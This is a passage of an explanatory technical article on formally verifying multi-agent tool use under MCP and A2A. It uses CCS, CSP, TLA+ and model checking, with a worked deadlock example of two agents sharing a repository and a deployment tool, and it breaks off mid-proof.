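# Formal verification of multi-agent tool use with process calculi and model checking

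## What is being checked, and what a check can show

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a description of a system has a stated property in every case the description allows. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, railway signalling and network protocols, and more recently to multi-agent tool use. In multi-agent tool use, the description covers several AI agents, the tools they share and the rules by which they take turns. The usual aim is to show that the agents never block one another permanently and that none of them acts without permission.

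A process calculus is a small formal language for describing a system as processes that act and communicate. A model checker is a program that explores the states of such a description and reports whether a property holds. Both deal with the messages between an agent and the rest of the world, not with what happens inside the language model.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model inside an ordinary program. When the text contains a tool request, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

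The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages between AI applications and the programs that offer them tools. Its *Architecture overview* uses "host" for the AI application and "server" for a program that offers tools, such as access to a database. The host creates one client for each server, and the client carries the messages between them.

1. The client sends `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema that fixes which arguments a call may have.
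2. The host puts the list into the model's input. The model may then produce a request for one of the tools.
3. The host intercepts the request and passes it to the right client, which sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, such as `weather_current` and "San Francisco".
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result or an error, which the host adds to the conversation.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is 2026-07-28, according to the project's versions page, and the project's roadmap, updated in November, sets 30 March 2027 as the target for its successor (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current revision matters to anyone modelling MCP because it removes the opening handshake between client and server and the option to keep a session, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries its own version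 and capabilities, and any copy of a server can answer it.

That leaves less hidden state to describe. But state that must persist between calls, such as a shopping basket or an open database transaction, is now identified by a handle, a string that the server returns in one result and the language model must copy into later calls. The specification's page on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), advises servers with authenticated callers to treat a handle only as a name and to check the caller's authorisation on every call.

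A server can also respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a person's confirmation. The client then resends the call with that input under a new request number. In the meantime, the server may have handled another client's call, and the facts the person confirmed may no longer be true.

Two agents in separate applications can share a tool without any special arrangement, because a remote server typically serves many clients. Neither agent sees the other's requests. They may also have different information about the tools, because a client can keep a tool list for as long as the server's caching hint allows (five minutes in the official example), and notices that the list has changed are not guaranteed to arrive. No message in the exchange above reserves a tool for one client, so if only one agent at a time may use a tool, the server's developer has to build the lock.

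### How an agent hands work to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for delegation. Its *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for agents that can come from different vendors and work together without access to each other's internals. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The delegating agent sends it a message with the `SendMessage` operation. The reply is either another message, which completes the interaction, or a task, which has an identifier and a state. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, the receiving agent works until the task reaches an interrupted state, where it needs input or authorisation, or a terminal state: completed, cancelled, rejected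 or failed. The task's outputs are called artifacts.

The delegating agent can meanwhile check the task's state with `GetTask`, follow it with `SubscribeToTask` or cancel it with `CancelTask`. (These are the version 1.0 names that the Agentic AI Foundation lists; older guides use different ones.) According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1.0 messages, subscribing to a task that has already ended returns an error, so a client that subscribes too late gets no update and has to find out what happened another way.

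A single system can use both protocols. The A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* illustrates how one agent can delegate to another through A2A, while the second agent uses its own tools through MCP.

### Two agents and two tools

Suppose a software team runs two agents. Agent A, the coder, writes changes to a program. Agent B, the releaser, deploys finished versions. They share a repository R, which stores the code, and a deployment tool D, which installs a version on the live servers and holds the live configuration. Both tools are exclusive, meaning that once an agent takes one, nobody else can use it until that agent gives it back.

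To make a change, A takes R and then D, because it needs the live configuration to finish the job. B takes D to reserve the release slot and then R to fetch the code. Each agent returns both tools when it finishes. Before B deploys, a person must approve the deployment and may withdraw the approval until the deployment happens.

Each routine is sensible by itself. But if A has taken R and B has taken D, then A waits for D while B waits for R, and neither will ever release what it holds.

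### States, traces and two kinds of property

A state is a record of everything in the system that affects what can happen next. If we leave the approval aside for a moment, it is enough in this example to know who holds which tool. A transition is a step from one state to another, with a label that names the action. A labelled transition system (LTS) puts these together. It consists of a set of states *S*, a starting state *s₀*, a set of action labels *L*, and a set of steps (*s*, *a*, *s′*), each of which means that action *a* can lead from state *s* to state *s′*. The two agents give an LTS small enough to write out in full:

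| State | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| Both tools free | A takes R; B takes D |
| A holds R | A takes D; B takes D |
| A holds R and D | A returns both |
| B holds D | B takes R; A takes R |
| B holds D and R | B returns both |
| A holds R, B holds D | none |

The state in the bottom row is a deadlock: a reachable state, other than successful termination, in which no process can take a step.

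A trace is a finite sequence of visible actions that a process can perform, such as ⟨A takes R, A takes D, A returns both⟩. Some steps are internal to one process, and no other process can see or influence them. These silent steps are usually written τ and do not appear in the trace.

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "B never deploys without an approval that still stands". One finite trace is enough to refute it, for example one in which the person approves, the person withdraws the approval, and B then deploys. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "B eventually carries out every deployment whose approval stands". No finite trace refutes this by itself, because B might still deploy at the next step. Refuting it requires a complete run that deadlocks or loops forever without B carrying out a deployment whose approval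 stands. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction for concurrent programs in 1977.

A language-model agent may stop calling tools, so a liveness claim about it must assume that it continues, whereas a safety claim needs no such assumption. To establish freedom from deadlock, a checker has to examine the states themselves, because a trace records what happened but not what could have happened next.

### Why tests miss what a search finds

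A test runs the system in only one order of events, set by the timing of that run. How much this matters depends on how narrow the window for deadlock is. Suppose each agent asks for its second tool five seconds after taking its first, which is plausible when a language model runs in between, and that A and B each start at a random moment within the same minute. They deadlock whenever they start less than five seconds apart, which happens in about one run in six, so testing would find the deadlock within an hour.

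The approval is a harder case. Suppose the software in front of D checks that the approval still stands, then installs the new version fifty milliseconds later. If the approval is withdrawn between the check and the installation, a deployment that is no longer approved goes through. Testers rarely withdraw an approval at all. Even if every test included a withdrawal at a random moment in the minute before the installation, on average only one run in 1,200 would hit that window, and a hundred runs would miss it more than nine times in ten.

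More testing is a poor remedy because the number of possible orderings grows so quickly. Two agents that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such agents can interleave theirs in about 5.5 trillion.

A model checker avoids running the orders one by one. It starts from the initial state, works out every possible next step, and adds each state it reaches to a list unless the state is there already. It then does the same for every state on the list. If it meets a state that violates the property, it stops and returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there. If it runs out of new states, the property holds in every state that the model can reach, whatever the order of events. (For liveness the checker also has to look for loops.)

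The saving arises because different orders reach the same states. If a state records only how many steps each of the two ten-step agents has completed, the 184,756 orders pass through just 11 × 11 = 121 states, and three such agents have 1,331. The number of states still grows steeply with each added agent or piece of data, and the search ends only if the set of reachable states is finite.

These results apply to a model that someone has to write. The fifty-millisecond window appears only if the model treats the check and the installation as two separate steps. If the modeler merges them into one action, verification misses the fault. Tests do not have this weakness because they run the real software, including the parts that nobody thought to describe.

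### CSP, CCS and a seventeen-year-old flaw

The two classic process calculi are CSP and CCS. CSP originated in Tony Hoare's 1978 article *Communicating Sequential Processes*, and he developed the theory into a book of the same name in 1985. Robin Milner's *A Calculus of Communicating Systems*, published in 1980, gave CCS its name. Both calculi treat a system as a set of processes that affect one another only by communicating, which suits agents and tools because they also interact only through messages.

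FDR (Failures-Divergences Refinement), a checker for CSP, appeared in the early 1990s. It tests whether one CSP process allows every behaviour of another, so the more permissive process can serve as the specification. Its best-known success concerned a security protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed in 1978, in which two parties confirm each other's identity by exchanging encrypted random numbers. Gavin Lowe published an attack on the protocol in 1995, and in 1996 he showed how FDR finds it automatically.

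Lowe wrote the two honest parties as CSP processes and added an intruder who could intercept any message, replay it, or build a new one from whatever he had learned. The attack needs two runs of the protocol at once. Alice starts a run with Mallory, who is dishonest. Mallory re-encrypts her opening message and sends it to Bob as if it came from her. Bob replies with a secret number, encrypted so that only Alice can read it, and Mallory forwards the reply to her. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply and, as the protocol requires, returns the number to him. Mallory can then use the number to convince Bob that he is Alice.

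Alice and Bob both followed the rules. The fault was in how the two runs interleaved, and it had been in the protocol for seventeen years. Lowe fixed it by adding the responder's name to the reply, after which FDR found no attack. That search covered only one initiator, one responder and the intruder, so Lowe also proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one. Lowe's model let the intruder take any action available to an attacker, without predicting which he would choose, and a verifier can treat a language model in the same way.

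### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the team fixes the rules for A and B, and a model checker finds no fault in the new version. This result alone does not show that the agents are safe, because whether the protocol is sound, whether the running system follows it, and whether the agents' actions are any good are separate questions. The methods are much better at answering some of these questions than others.

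A protocol is sound if the fault in question cannot occur as long as every participant follows the rules. Model checking can test this directly, and for the model as written, the result is as conclusive as a proof.

Establishing that the running system follows the protocol takes further machinery, such as a gate, a component that every tool call must pass before it takes effect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. A model that includes a human approver therefore fits only some of the applications that conform to MCP. The MCP maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that authorisation assumes a person with a browser at the moment of consent, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for an absent user, and that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. If B runs at night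 on such a key, a proof that assumes somebody approves every deployment does not apply to it. The specification does require servers to implement access controls, so the server in front of D is a better place for the check than the application around B.

The methods can establish hardly anything about the quality of what the agents do. An LTS has a label for "A commits a change" but none for whether the change is a good idea. If A commits a change that deletes customer records, the person approves it after a glance, and B deploys it, a model checker would find nothing wrong with the trace, because neither agent blocked the other and the approval was still in force when B deployed.

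## Writing agents and tools as processes

A person can fill in the six-row table of states for the coder A and the releaser B by hand, but the table for five agents and a dozen tools would be too large. In a process calculus, the modeller instead writes one short definition for each agent and tool, and fixed rules determine every step the combined system can take. A model checker applies those rules to build the LTS.

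### The operators of CCS

In CCS, each name *a* has a sending action `a!` and a receiving action `a?`. Textbooks usually put a bar over one of the two instead, but *Applied π* (Sewell, 2000) gives `!` and `?` as the plain-text form. The silent step τ has no matching action.

*Algebraic Process Calculi* (Nestmann, 2019) defines each operator by rules for the steps it permits. In the rules below, P —α→ P′ means that P can perform α and then behave as P′, where α is any action, including τ. The process `0` has no steps.

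- Prefix, `α.P`, performs α and continues as P. The rule has no conditions: α.P —α→ P.
- Choice, `P + Q`, can take any first step that P or Q can take, and that step discards the other side. If P —α→ P′, then P + Q —α→ P′, and likewise for Q.
- Parallel composition, `P | Q`, runs both processes and has two kinds of step. Either process can move alone: if P —α→ P′, then P | Q —α→ P′ | Q. Or the two can shake hands: if P —a!→ P′ and Q —a?→ Q′, then P | Q —τ→ P′ | Q′.
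- Restriction, `P \ L`, forbids the outside world to take part in the actions named in the set L. If P —α→ P′ and α is neither the sending nor the receiving half of a name in L, then P \ L —α→ P′ \ L. Silent steps always pass.

A definition may also mention itself, which makes the process repeat. That is enough to write the running example:

```
A = takeR!.takeD!.releaseD!.releaseR!.A
B = takeD!.takeR!.releaseR!.releaseD!.B
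R = takeR?.releaseR?.R
D = takeD?.releaseD?.D

System = (A | B | R | D) \ {takeR, takeD, releaseR, releaseD}
```

In the first step of `System`, the prefix rule lets A perform `takeR!` and R perform `takeR?`. The handshake rule joins these into one silent step, and the rule for moving alone leaves B and D unchanged. Restriction allows the step because it is a τ. R is now at `releaseR?`, so if B reaches `takeR!`, it has no partner and must wait, even though the model contains no explicit instruction to wait.

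The restriction is easy to forget, but exclusive access to the tool depends on it. Without it, the rule for moving alone would let B perform `takeR!` with a partner outside the model, even while A holds R.

Nestmann also states the expansion law, under which a parallel composition is bisimilar to a choice between all its possible next steps. (Bisimilar means, roughly, that each can match every step of the other, indefinitely.) Applied to the example, with L for the restricted names and a subscript for a process that has taken one step, it gives:

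```
System ~ τ.((A₁ | B | R₁ | D) \ L) + τ.((A | B₁ | R | D₁) \ L)
```

These are the two entries in the top row of the earlier table, "A takes R" and "B takes D". Repeating the expansion for each new state produces the rest. The result has ten reachable states instead of six because the agents now return their tools one at a time. For example, B can take D after A has returned it but while A still holds R.

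Every handshake becomes τ and loses its label, so an outside observer sees `System` as a sequence of silent steps and cannot tell which agent took which tool. To make events visible, the modeller has to add actions outside the restricted set, such as a `commit!` between A's second take and its first release.

### Shared events in CSP

CSP calls its actions events and does not divide them into sending and receiving halves. Its main operators are these, with the plain-text form that the University of Oxford's *Defining Processes* lists for the checker FDR:

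- Prefix, a → P or `a -> P`, performs the event a and continues as P.
- External choice, P □ Q or `P [] Q`, offers the first events of both sides. A visible event from either side settles the choice. A silent step does not: if P —τ→ P′, then P □ Q —τ→ P′ □ Q, and Q is still on offer.
- Internal choice, P ⊓ Q or `P |~| Q`, takes a silent step to P or a silent step to Q, and nothing outside can affect which.
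- Parallel composition over a set X of events, `P [| X |] Q`, requires both processes to take part in any event in X. Each performs its other events alone. `P ||| Q` is the case where X is empty.
- Hiding, `P \ X`, turns every event in X into a silent step.

`STOP` is the process that does nothing, and `SKIP` is the process that terminates successfully. Only `STOP` counts as a deadlock.

The backslash is easy to misread because CCS and CSP use it differently. In CCS, `P \ {a}` prevents P from performing *a* with an outside process, whereas in CSP the same expression lets P perform *a* whenever it is ready to and hides the event from outside processes.

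The deeper difference is that a CCS handshake always has two parties, whereas a CSP event can have any number. A CCS handshake produces τ, which cannot synchronise with any other action, so a third process can never join. When two CSP processes perform *a* together, the result is still *a*, so another parallel composition can require a third process to take part, and another can add a fourth.

This changes how to write the example. Suppose A and B both used a plain event `takeR`, and the modeller put them in parallel with `takeR` and `takeD` as shared events. A would offer only `takeR`, B would offer only `takeD`, each would need the other to join in, and the system would be stuck before anyone had taken a tool. That deadlock is an error in the model. The usual remedy is to include the agent's name in the event, as in this script for FDR:

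```
datatype Agent = a | b
datatype Tool  = r | d
channel take, release : Agent.Tool

A = take.a.r -> take.a.d -> release.a.d -> release.a.r -> A
B = take.b.d -> take.b.r -> release.b.r -> release.b.d -> B

Lock(t) = take?i!t -> release!i!t -> Lock(t)

System = (A ||| B) [| {| take, release |} |] (Lock(r) ||| Lock(d))
```

The expression `{| take, release |}` stands for every event on those two channels. In `Lock(t)`, `?i` accepts any agent and binds `i` to it, so only the agent that took a tool can release it. The CCS version lacks this check. Its R would accept a release from any agent, and the model is right only because neither agent returns a tool it does not hold. According to the Oxford page, a full stop after a question mark acts as another question mark, so `take?i.t` would make `t` a new variable and the process for R would accept requests for D.

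Events with several parties suit the approval. The modeller can write the person's decision as a process of its own:

```
NotApproved = approve -> Approved
Approved    = withdraw -> NotApproved [] deploy -> NotApproved
```

If B, the server behind D and this process all share the event `deploy`, a deployment happens only when B requests it, the server is ready and the approval is still valid. This model is compact, but it treats the check and the installation as a single event, so it cannot show the fifty-millisecond window between them. In CCS, the check and the installation would need separate handshakes, so the model would include the gap automatically.

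### Who makes the choice

Suppose an agent ends its job by committing its change or aborting it, and the process it reports to accepts only a commit. Here is the partner, with two candidate models of the agent:

```
Partner = commit -> SKIP
Menu    = commit -> SKIP [] abort -> SKIP
Decided = commit -> SKIP |~| abort -> SKIP
```

The modeller composes either `Menu` or `Decided` with `Partner`, synchronising on the events `commit` and `abort`. `Menu` offers both events and `Partner` offers only `commit`, so `commit` happens and both processes terminate. `Decided` first takes a silent step, after which it offers only one of the two events. The run ends the same way if that event is `commit`, but the processes deadlock if it is `abort`, because `Partner` does not offer it.

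Leaving termination aside, the two systems have the same traces, the empty one and ⟨commit⟩, so comparing traces would not reveal the deadlock.

`Decided` is the right way to model a language model. In MCP, the host reads the tool request from text the language model has already produced, so the server's readiness cannot influence the request. Using external choice (□) instead would let the server pick the language model's output. The checker would then explore only the decisions the server is ready to accept, and report no errors.

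A host can narrow the options by listing only the tools currently allowed. The decision is still an internal choice from this shorter list, which may be out of date by the time the request arrives. A server can also reject an unsuitable request with an error. In that case the server accepts `abort` and then sends a reply, and the model should include both steps.

Some deadlocks found by checking every possible decision will involve choices that a particular language model almost never makes. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in *TraceFix*. Their system generates coordination protocols for language-model agents and checks every branch of each decision, however unlikely, against every ordering of the other agents' steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related approach that treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state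 machine.

The same distinction applies to the choice of tool. In FDR's notation, an agent that begins with `take.a?t` takes whichever tool is free, because `?` makes an external choice. With `take.a$t`, the agent chooses a tool first and waits if another agent has it. An agent driven by a language model needs `$` unless the software around it assigns the next free tool.

The choice between incoming messages should usually be external. An agent waiting on a tool call has to handle a result or an error, whichever arrives. If the modeller writes this as an internal choice, the agent may commit to accepting only a result. If an error then arrives, the model deadlocks where the real program would have continued.

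In TraceFix, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks, and the pipeline made 29 attempts to repair the ones that failed the checker. In seven of those attempts, an agent had committed to receiving on one branch before a message for that branch was certain to come. The repair combined the choice and the receipt into a single step, so that the available message determines the branch. In CSP terms, which Xia and colleagues do not use, this replaces an internal choice with an external one.

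CCS has only one choice operator, so it uses silent steps, written τ, to distinguish internal choice from external choice. The external version of the example is `commit!.0 + abort!.0`, and the internal version is `τ.commit!.0 + τ.abort!.0`. A reader has to notice the τ's to tell them apart. Message sequence charts, which draw each participant as a vertical lifeline and each message as an arrow between lifelines, can record the same distinction by showing which lifeline owns the choice. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, use charts for coordination between agents, and *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) adds conditions to choices that belong to a single lifeline.

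### How much happens in one event

In the running example, taking a tool is one event. In practice an agent sends a request and gets a reply, so the model needs a separate event for each if anything important can happen between them.

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) splits an MCP tool call into four stages: the call arrives, the server validates its arguments against the tool's schema, the tool executes, and a result comes back. Call, execution, result and error are visible in the model, while validation is a silent step that leads either to execution or to an error. Because call and execution are separate, other processes can act between them, such as a person withdrawing an approval. Making validation silent is reasonable when no property mentions it, but it would have to be visible to check a property such as "no tool runs on unvalidated arguments".

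Splitting the event also forces the modeller to decide what a tool does when it is busy. `Lock(t)` says nothing to an agent that wants a tool somebody else holds; the agent simply waits. Many real servers would return an error instead. A lock for a single tool, with separate channels for requests and replies, might look like this:

```
Free    = request?i -> grant!i -> Held(i)
Held(i) = release!i -> Free [] request?j -> busy!j -> Held(i)
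```

Now suppose A holds R, B holds D, and each responds to `busy` by asking again without giving anything back. This is a livelock rather than a deadlock, because some process can always take a step. The agents' requests are refused forever, and neither gets any work done. The design flaw is the same as before, but a check for deadlock alone would miss it.

Choosing a process's alphabet, the set of actions it can take part in, requires a similar judgement. The formal model can leave out the language model's reasoning and the files it reads if no other process and no property depends on them, but it must include every route to a shared tool. If A also has a command line that can write to the repository without taking R, a formal model that omits this action will show R as exclusive when it is not.

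Once the whole system is assembled, the modeller can remove more detail by hiding events. To check only the order of approvals and deployments, they can hide the locking with `System \ {| take, release |}`. Hidden events still happen, but as silent steps. If an agent can take and release a tool forever without doing anything else, hiding those two events produces an endless sequence of silent steps, and the checker may report a livelock even though the agent's activity is routine.

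### Messages that wait in queues

Both CCS and CSP are synchronous: a message passes only when sender and receiver are ready at the same moment. Networks do not work this way, and Sewell notes that calculi in which a sender does not wait are a closer fit to packet-switched networks. Neither calculus needs a new operator for this. A queue is another process, and the smallest one holds a single message:

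```
Buffer = put?m -> get!m -> Buffer
```

The sender performs `put` and moves on, and the receiver performs `get` when it is ready. A second `put` must wait until the first message has left the buffer. Connecting the output of one buffer to the input of another makes a two-place queue.

Adding buffers to a model can change whether it deadlocks. Suppose agents A and B each send a status report and then read the other's. If communication is synchronous, each agent waits for the other to receive its report, and they deadlock. With a one-place buffer in each direction, both agents can send their reports, read the other's and finish. Checking the synchronous model therefore gives a false alarm if the real system queues messages, and checking the buffered model misses a real deadlock if each sender has to wait until its message is received.

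Queues add further faults. B may deploy before reading a message that withdraws a person's approval. An agent may also stop before it has read all its messages. In TraceFix, six of the repair attempts concerned a coordinating agent that exited after receiving the number of messages it expected. Another agent then retried a failed step and sent one more.

The modeller must also specify what happens when a queue is full. In the CSP buffer, the sender waits, which can itself cause a deadlock. Xia and colleagues instead limit queues to three messages by default, and their checker reports any run that would exceed the limit as a violation. Senders therefore never wait and no message is silently lost, but a protocol can fail the check simply because the limit is too low.

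Their results suggest that queues are harder to get right than locks. All nine tasks that used only locks passed the checker at the first attempt, and all 18 tasks that needed repair had message channels. The nine lock-only tasks are a small sample from three task families, two of which have the same number of agents, locks and reachable states at every level of difficulty. Still, the two-tool problem of A and B has a textbook solution, while the order in which messages arrive and retries occur is particular to each system.

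A pair of synchronous events is usually an adequate model of an ordinary tool call, where the caller waits for the result. Sewell explains that an asynchronous sender that waits for an explicit acknowledgement behaves much as if the message had passed by synchronous handshake. Unacknowledged notifications, such as MCP's notice that a tool list has changed, need to be modelled with a queue, perhaps one that can lose messages.

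### TLA+ and PlusCal

Many people who model agents use neither calculus. TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, describes a system by its variables and the ways they may change. *AgentRFC* (2026) gives the general form as *Init* ∧ □[*Next*]_vars. *Init* describes the starting states, and *Next* describes the permitted steps. The box here means "always" and has nothing to do with CSP's external choice. The subscript allows steps in which no variable changes. In TLA+, A's first step could read:

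```
A_takes_R ==
  /\ pcA = 0   /\ holder["R"] = "none"
  /\ pcA' = 1  /\ holder' = [holder EXCEPT !["R"] = "A"]
  /\ pcB' = pcB
```

The sign `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The counters `pcA` and `pcB` record how far each agent has got. The last line is necessary because without it, B's counter could take any value. The modeller can avoid most of this by writing in PlusCal, a notation that resembles pseudocode, which a translator turns into TLA+.

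TraceFix, AgentRFC and *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) all use TLA+, the last to look for failures that appear only when several agent protocols run together. TLA+ is attractive partly because safety properties can refer directly to data stored in variables. For example, whether a deployment is permitted may depend on who approved it, for which version and when. In CSP, this data has to be passed as values in events or held in process parameters.

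TLA+ also has a proof system, TLAPS, which can prove a property for any number of agents, whereas a model checker covers one finite case. Such proofs take a lot of work, but coding agents have begun to do some of it. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which agents such as Codex and Claude Code construct TLAPS proofs and use the model checker's counterexamples to correct their intermediate claims. One of the specifications proved in this environment, for a disk queue in the TLC model checker, is more than 1,500 lines long and had no earlier proof.

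Language models can evidently write PlusCal too. In TraceFix, 30 of the 48 protocols passed on the first attempt and the rest passed within four repairs. Only three of the 29 repair attempts concerned syntax. Xia and colleagues tried only PlusCal, so this does not show that the same model would do worse in CSP.

The argument for using process calculi is that they make it hard to model an agent that acts on information it doesn't have. A CSP process, like an agent, gets information about the rest of the system only through events it takes part in. In TLA+, any step may read any variable, so a modeller can easily write a B that waits until `approved` is true, even though the real B has only the information in the last message it received. TraceFix guards against this by having its agents coordinate through a fixed set of operations, mainly sending, receiving, and acquiring and releasing locks.

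PlusCal also has no separate operators for internal and external choice. It uses `either`/`or` for both, and the effect depends on where the modeller puts labels, because everything between one label and the next happens in a single step. If a branch must wait for its partner in the same step as the choice, the checker skips that branch whenever the partner is not ready, which amounts to external choice. If a label separates the choice from the wait, the agent commits first and may then get stuck. Leaving out that label could therefore remove the commit-or-abort deadlock from the model.

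CCS is the smallest of these languages and has a particularly well-developed theory of when two processes behave alike. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes CSLib, a library for the Lean proof assistant that includes a formalisation of CCS. Lean has checked a proof that bisimilarity is a congruence, so replacing a component with a bisimilar one leaves the whole system bisimilar to the original. CSP's particular strength is that a specification is itself a process, so the same language can express both the design and the requirement. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) also uses CSP to monitor systems as they run.

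CSP is better suited to the locks, decisions and handovers of A and B because the modeller must specify which process makes each choice and which processes take part in each event. TLA+ is usually easier to use when permission depends on a lot of stored data. The π-calculus can directly describe agents that acquire tools at run time, because it extends CCS with channels that processes create and pass to one another.

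### Model checkers and their input languages

The choice of notation largely settles the choice of tool, because each checker has its own input language.

| Checker | Input | How processes interact |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | CSPM, the machine-readable form of CSP | Events shared by two or more processes |
| mCRL2 | The mCRL2 language, a process algebra with data types | Actions that the modeller declares may combine |
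| CADP | LNT and the older standard language LOTOS, among others | Events shared by two or more processes |
| SPIN | Promela, which resembles a programming language | Shared variables, and channels of a stated capacity, where zero means a handshake |
| TLC | TLA+, including translated PlusCal | Shared variables, from which the modeller builds locks and queues |

None of the five tools uses plain CCS as its main input language, though smaller ones such as the Concurrency Workbench do. LNT may suit programmers who want a process calculus without the symbolic notation. *Guidelines for Producing Concise LNT Models* (2026) illustrates the language with models of the consensus protocol behind the Algorand blockchain.

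There are also libraries for agent developers. AgentiCraft's *Process Algebra (CSP)* documents a Python package that lets developers combine CSP operators as ordinary objects and builds the LTS for them. Its sample program builds a process that ends in `STOP` and then asserts that the process is free of deadlock, although the same page describes `STOP` as a deadlocked process. Developers should first try a new checker on a model with a known deadlock, such as A and B.

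## Finding deadlocks among agents that share tools

A deadlock is the easiest fault for a model checker to recognise because it can be identified from a single state. The running example has few enough states to search by hand.

### The search, state by state

Each agent has four positions in its routine. The coder is at A0 when it holds nothing, A1 when it holds R, A2 when it holds R and D, and A3 when it has returned D but still holds R. The releaser is at B0 when it holds nothing, B1 when it holds D, B2 when it holds D and R, and B3 when it has returned R but still holds D. The two positions determine which agent holds which tool, so a pair such as A1 B0 describes the whole system. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs.

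The search keeps a queue of states it has reached but not explored, and a set of all the states it has reached. Both begin with A0 B0. The search removes the first state from the queue, finds every step that state allows, and adds each resulting state to both the queue and the set unless the set already contains it. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

| | State explored | Steps it allows | Queue afterwards |
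|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 B0 | A takes R → A1 B0; B takes D → A0 B1 | A1 B0, A0 B1 |
| 2 | A1 B0 | A takes D → A2 B0; B takes D → A1 B1 | A0 B1, A2 B0, A1 B1 |
| 3 | A0 B1 | A takes R → A1 B1 (seen); B takes R → A0 B2 | A2 B0, A1 B1, A0 B2 |
| 4 | A2 B0 | A returns D → A3 B0 | A1 B1, A0 B2, A3 B0 |
| 5 | A1 B1 | **none** | A0 B2, A3 B0 |
| 6 | A0 B2 | B returns R → A0 B3 | A3 B0, A0 B3 |
| 7 | A3 B0 | A returns R → A0 B0 (seen); B takes D → A3 B1 | A0 B3, A3 B1 |
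| 8 | A0 B3 | B returns D → A0 B0 (seen); A takes R → A1 B3 | A3 B1, A1 B3 |
| 9 | A3 B1 | A returns R → A0 B1 (seen) | A1 B3 |
| 10 | A1 B3 | B returns D → A1 B0 (seen) | empty |

The fifth state, A1 B1, is the deadlock, and a checker would normally stop there. To build the counterexample, it also has to store each state's predecessor. A1 B1 came from A1 B0, which came from the start, so the counterexample is "A takes R, B takes D". Because the queue is first-in, first-out, the search finds a shortest route to each state, so no shorter counterexample exists.

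Continuing to the end gives ten reachable states. In five of the other six pairs, both agents would hold the same tool. The sixth, A3 B3, is consistent with both locks, since A would hold only R and B only D. But it could be reached only from A2 B3 or A3 B2, and both are impossible.

TLC, the checker for TLA+, searches in the same way. Yu, Manolios and Lamport introduced it in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, and engineers at Compaq used it to find errors in the protocol that keeps a multiprocessor's caches consistent. According to *TLC Model Checker*, TLC stores a short hash of each state it has seen instead of the state itself. This saves memory, but TLC will skip a new state if its hash matches an earlier one, so it prints an estimate of the probability that this happened.

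In FDR, the modeller checks for deadlock with one line, `assert System :[deadlock free [F]]`. The assertion has to name the whole system. The sample script on the home page of the University of Oxford's *FDR4* defines philosophers who each pick up two forks, and asserts that `PHIL(0)` is free of deadlock. This checks a single philosopher with no neighbours, who can always get both forks. Eight philosophers around a table can deadlock, because each picks up the forks in the same rotational order.

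### Both agents take R first

Now suppose B also takes R before D and returns them in the reverse order:

```
B = takeR!.takeD!.releaseD!.releaseR!.B
```

From the start, either A or B takes R, completes its routine and returns to the start. While one holds R, the other cannot begin. There are therefore seven reachable states: the start, three with A at work and three with B at work. Each has a next step, so there is no deadlock.

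The agents no longer hold tools at the same time, but they lose little as a result. In the original design, they did so only in the deadlock and in two states where one agent was waiting for the other to finish.

The order in which agents return tools does not affect whether they deadlock. If B returned R before D, the search would find an eighth state, in which A holds R and waits for D. B can still return D in that state, so A gets it.

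### Four conditions, and what it costs to remove one

In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, set out four conditions that hold together whenever programs deadlock over resources. In the example, they are:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can hold R, and the same goes for D.
- Hold and wait: A keeps R while it waits for D.
- No preemption: nobody can take R away from A before A has finished with it.
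- Circular wait: A waits for a tool that B holds, while B waits for a tool that A holds.

Removing any one of these prevents the deadlock, so the designer's problem is to find the one that the system can best do without.

Mutual exclusion is usually the hardest deadlock condition to remove. Two agents can safely read the same file, but Coffman and colleagues point out that they cannot share it while one is updating it. Each coding agent can have its own copy of a repository and merge the changes later. That does not work for D, because there is only one set of live servers.

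If A must request R and D together and gets both or neither, it never holds one while waiting for the other, which removes the hold-and-wait condition. However, the tools may sit idle for long periods. A also has to know at the start which tools it will need, and a language-model agent often finds that out halfway through the job.

Preemption means taking a tool away from one of the agents. Coffman and colleagues observe that this is easy with a processor, whose state the system can save and restore, but may in effect never be worthwhile if the task loses its progress. The same applies to an agent that has sent an email or made a payment, because no one can undo the action.

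A time limit is a form of preemption if it makes an agent give up something it holds. A server might grant R for ten minutes and then reclaim it, or A might return R after waiting thirty seconds for D. If A spends minutes on inference, it may keep writing to the repository after its time has expired, so the server has to check that each write comes from the current holder. If A stops waiting but keeps R and asks for D again, the time limit has removed none of the four conditions for deadlock.

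The fixed order used above removes circular wait. It works for any number of agents and tools, and the proof is short. Give every tool a different number, and let an agent request a tool only if its number is higher than that of every tool the agent already holds. Suppose there were nevertheless a circle of *k* agents, in which agent *i* holds tool *tᵢ* and waits for *tᵢ₊₁*, and the last agent waits for *t₁*. The rule then gives

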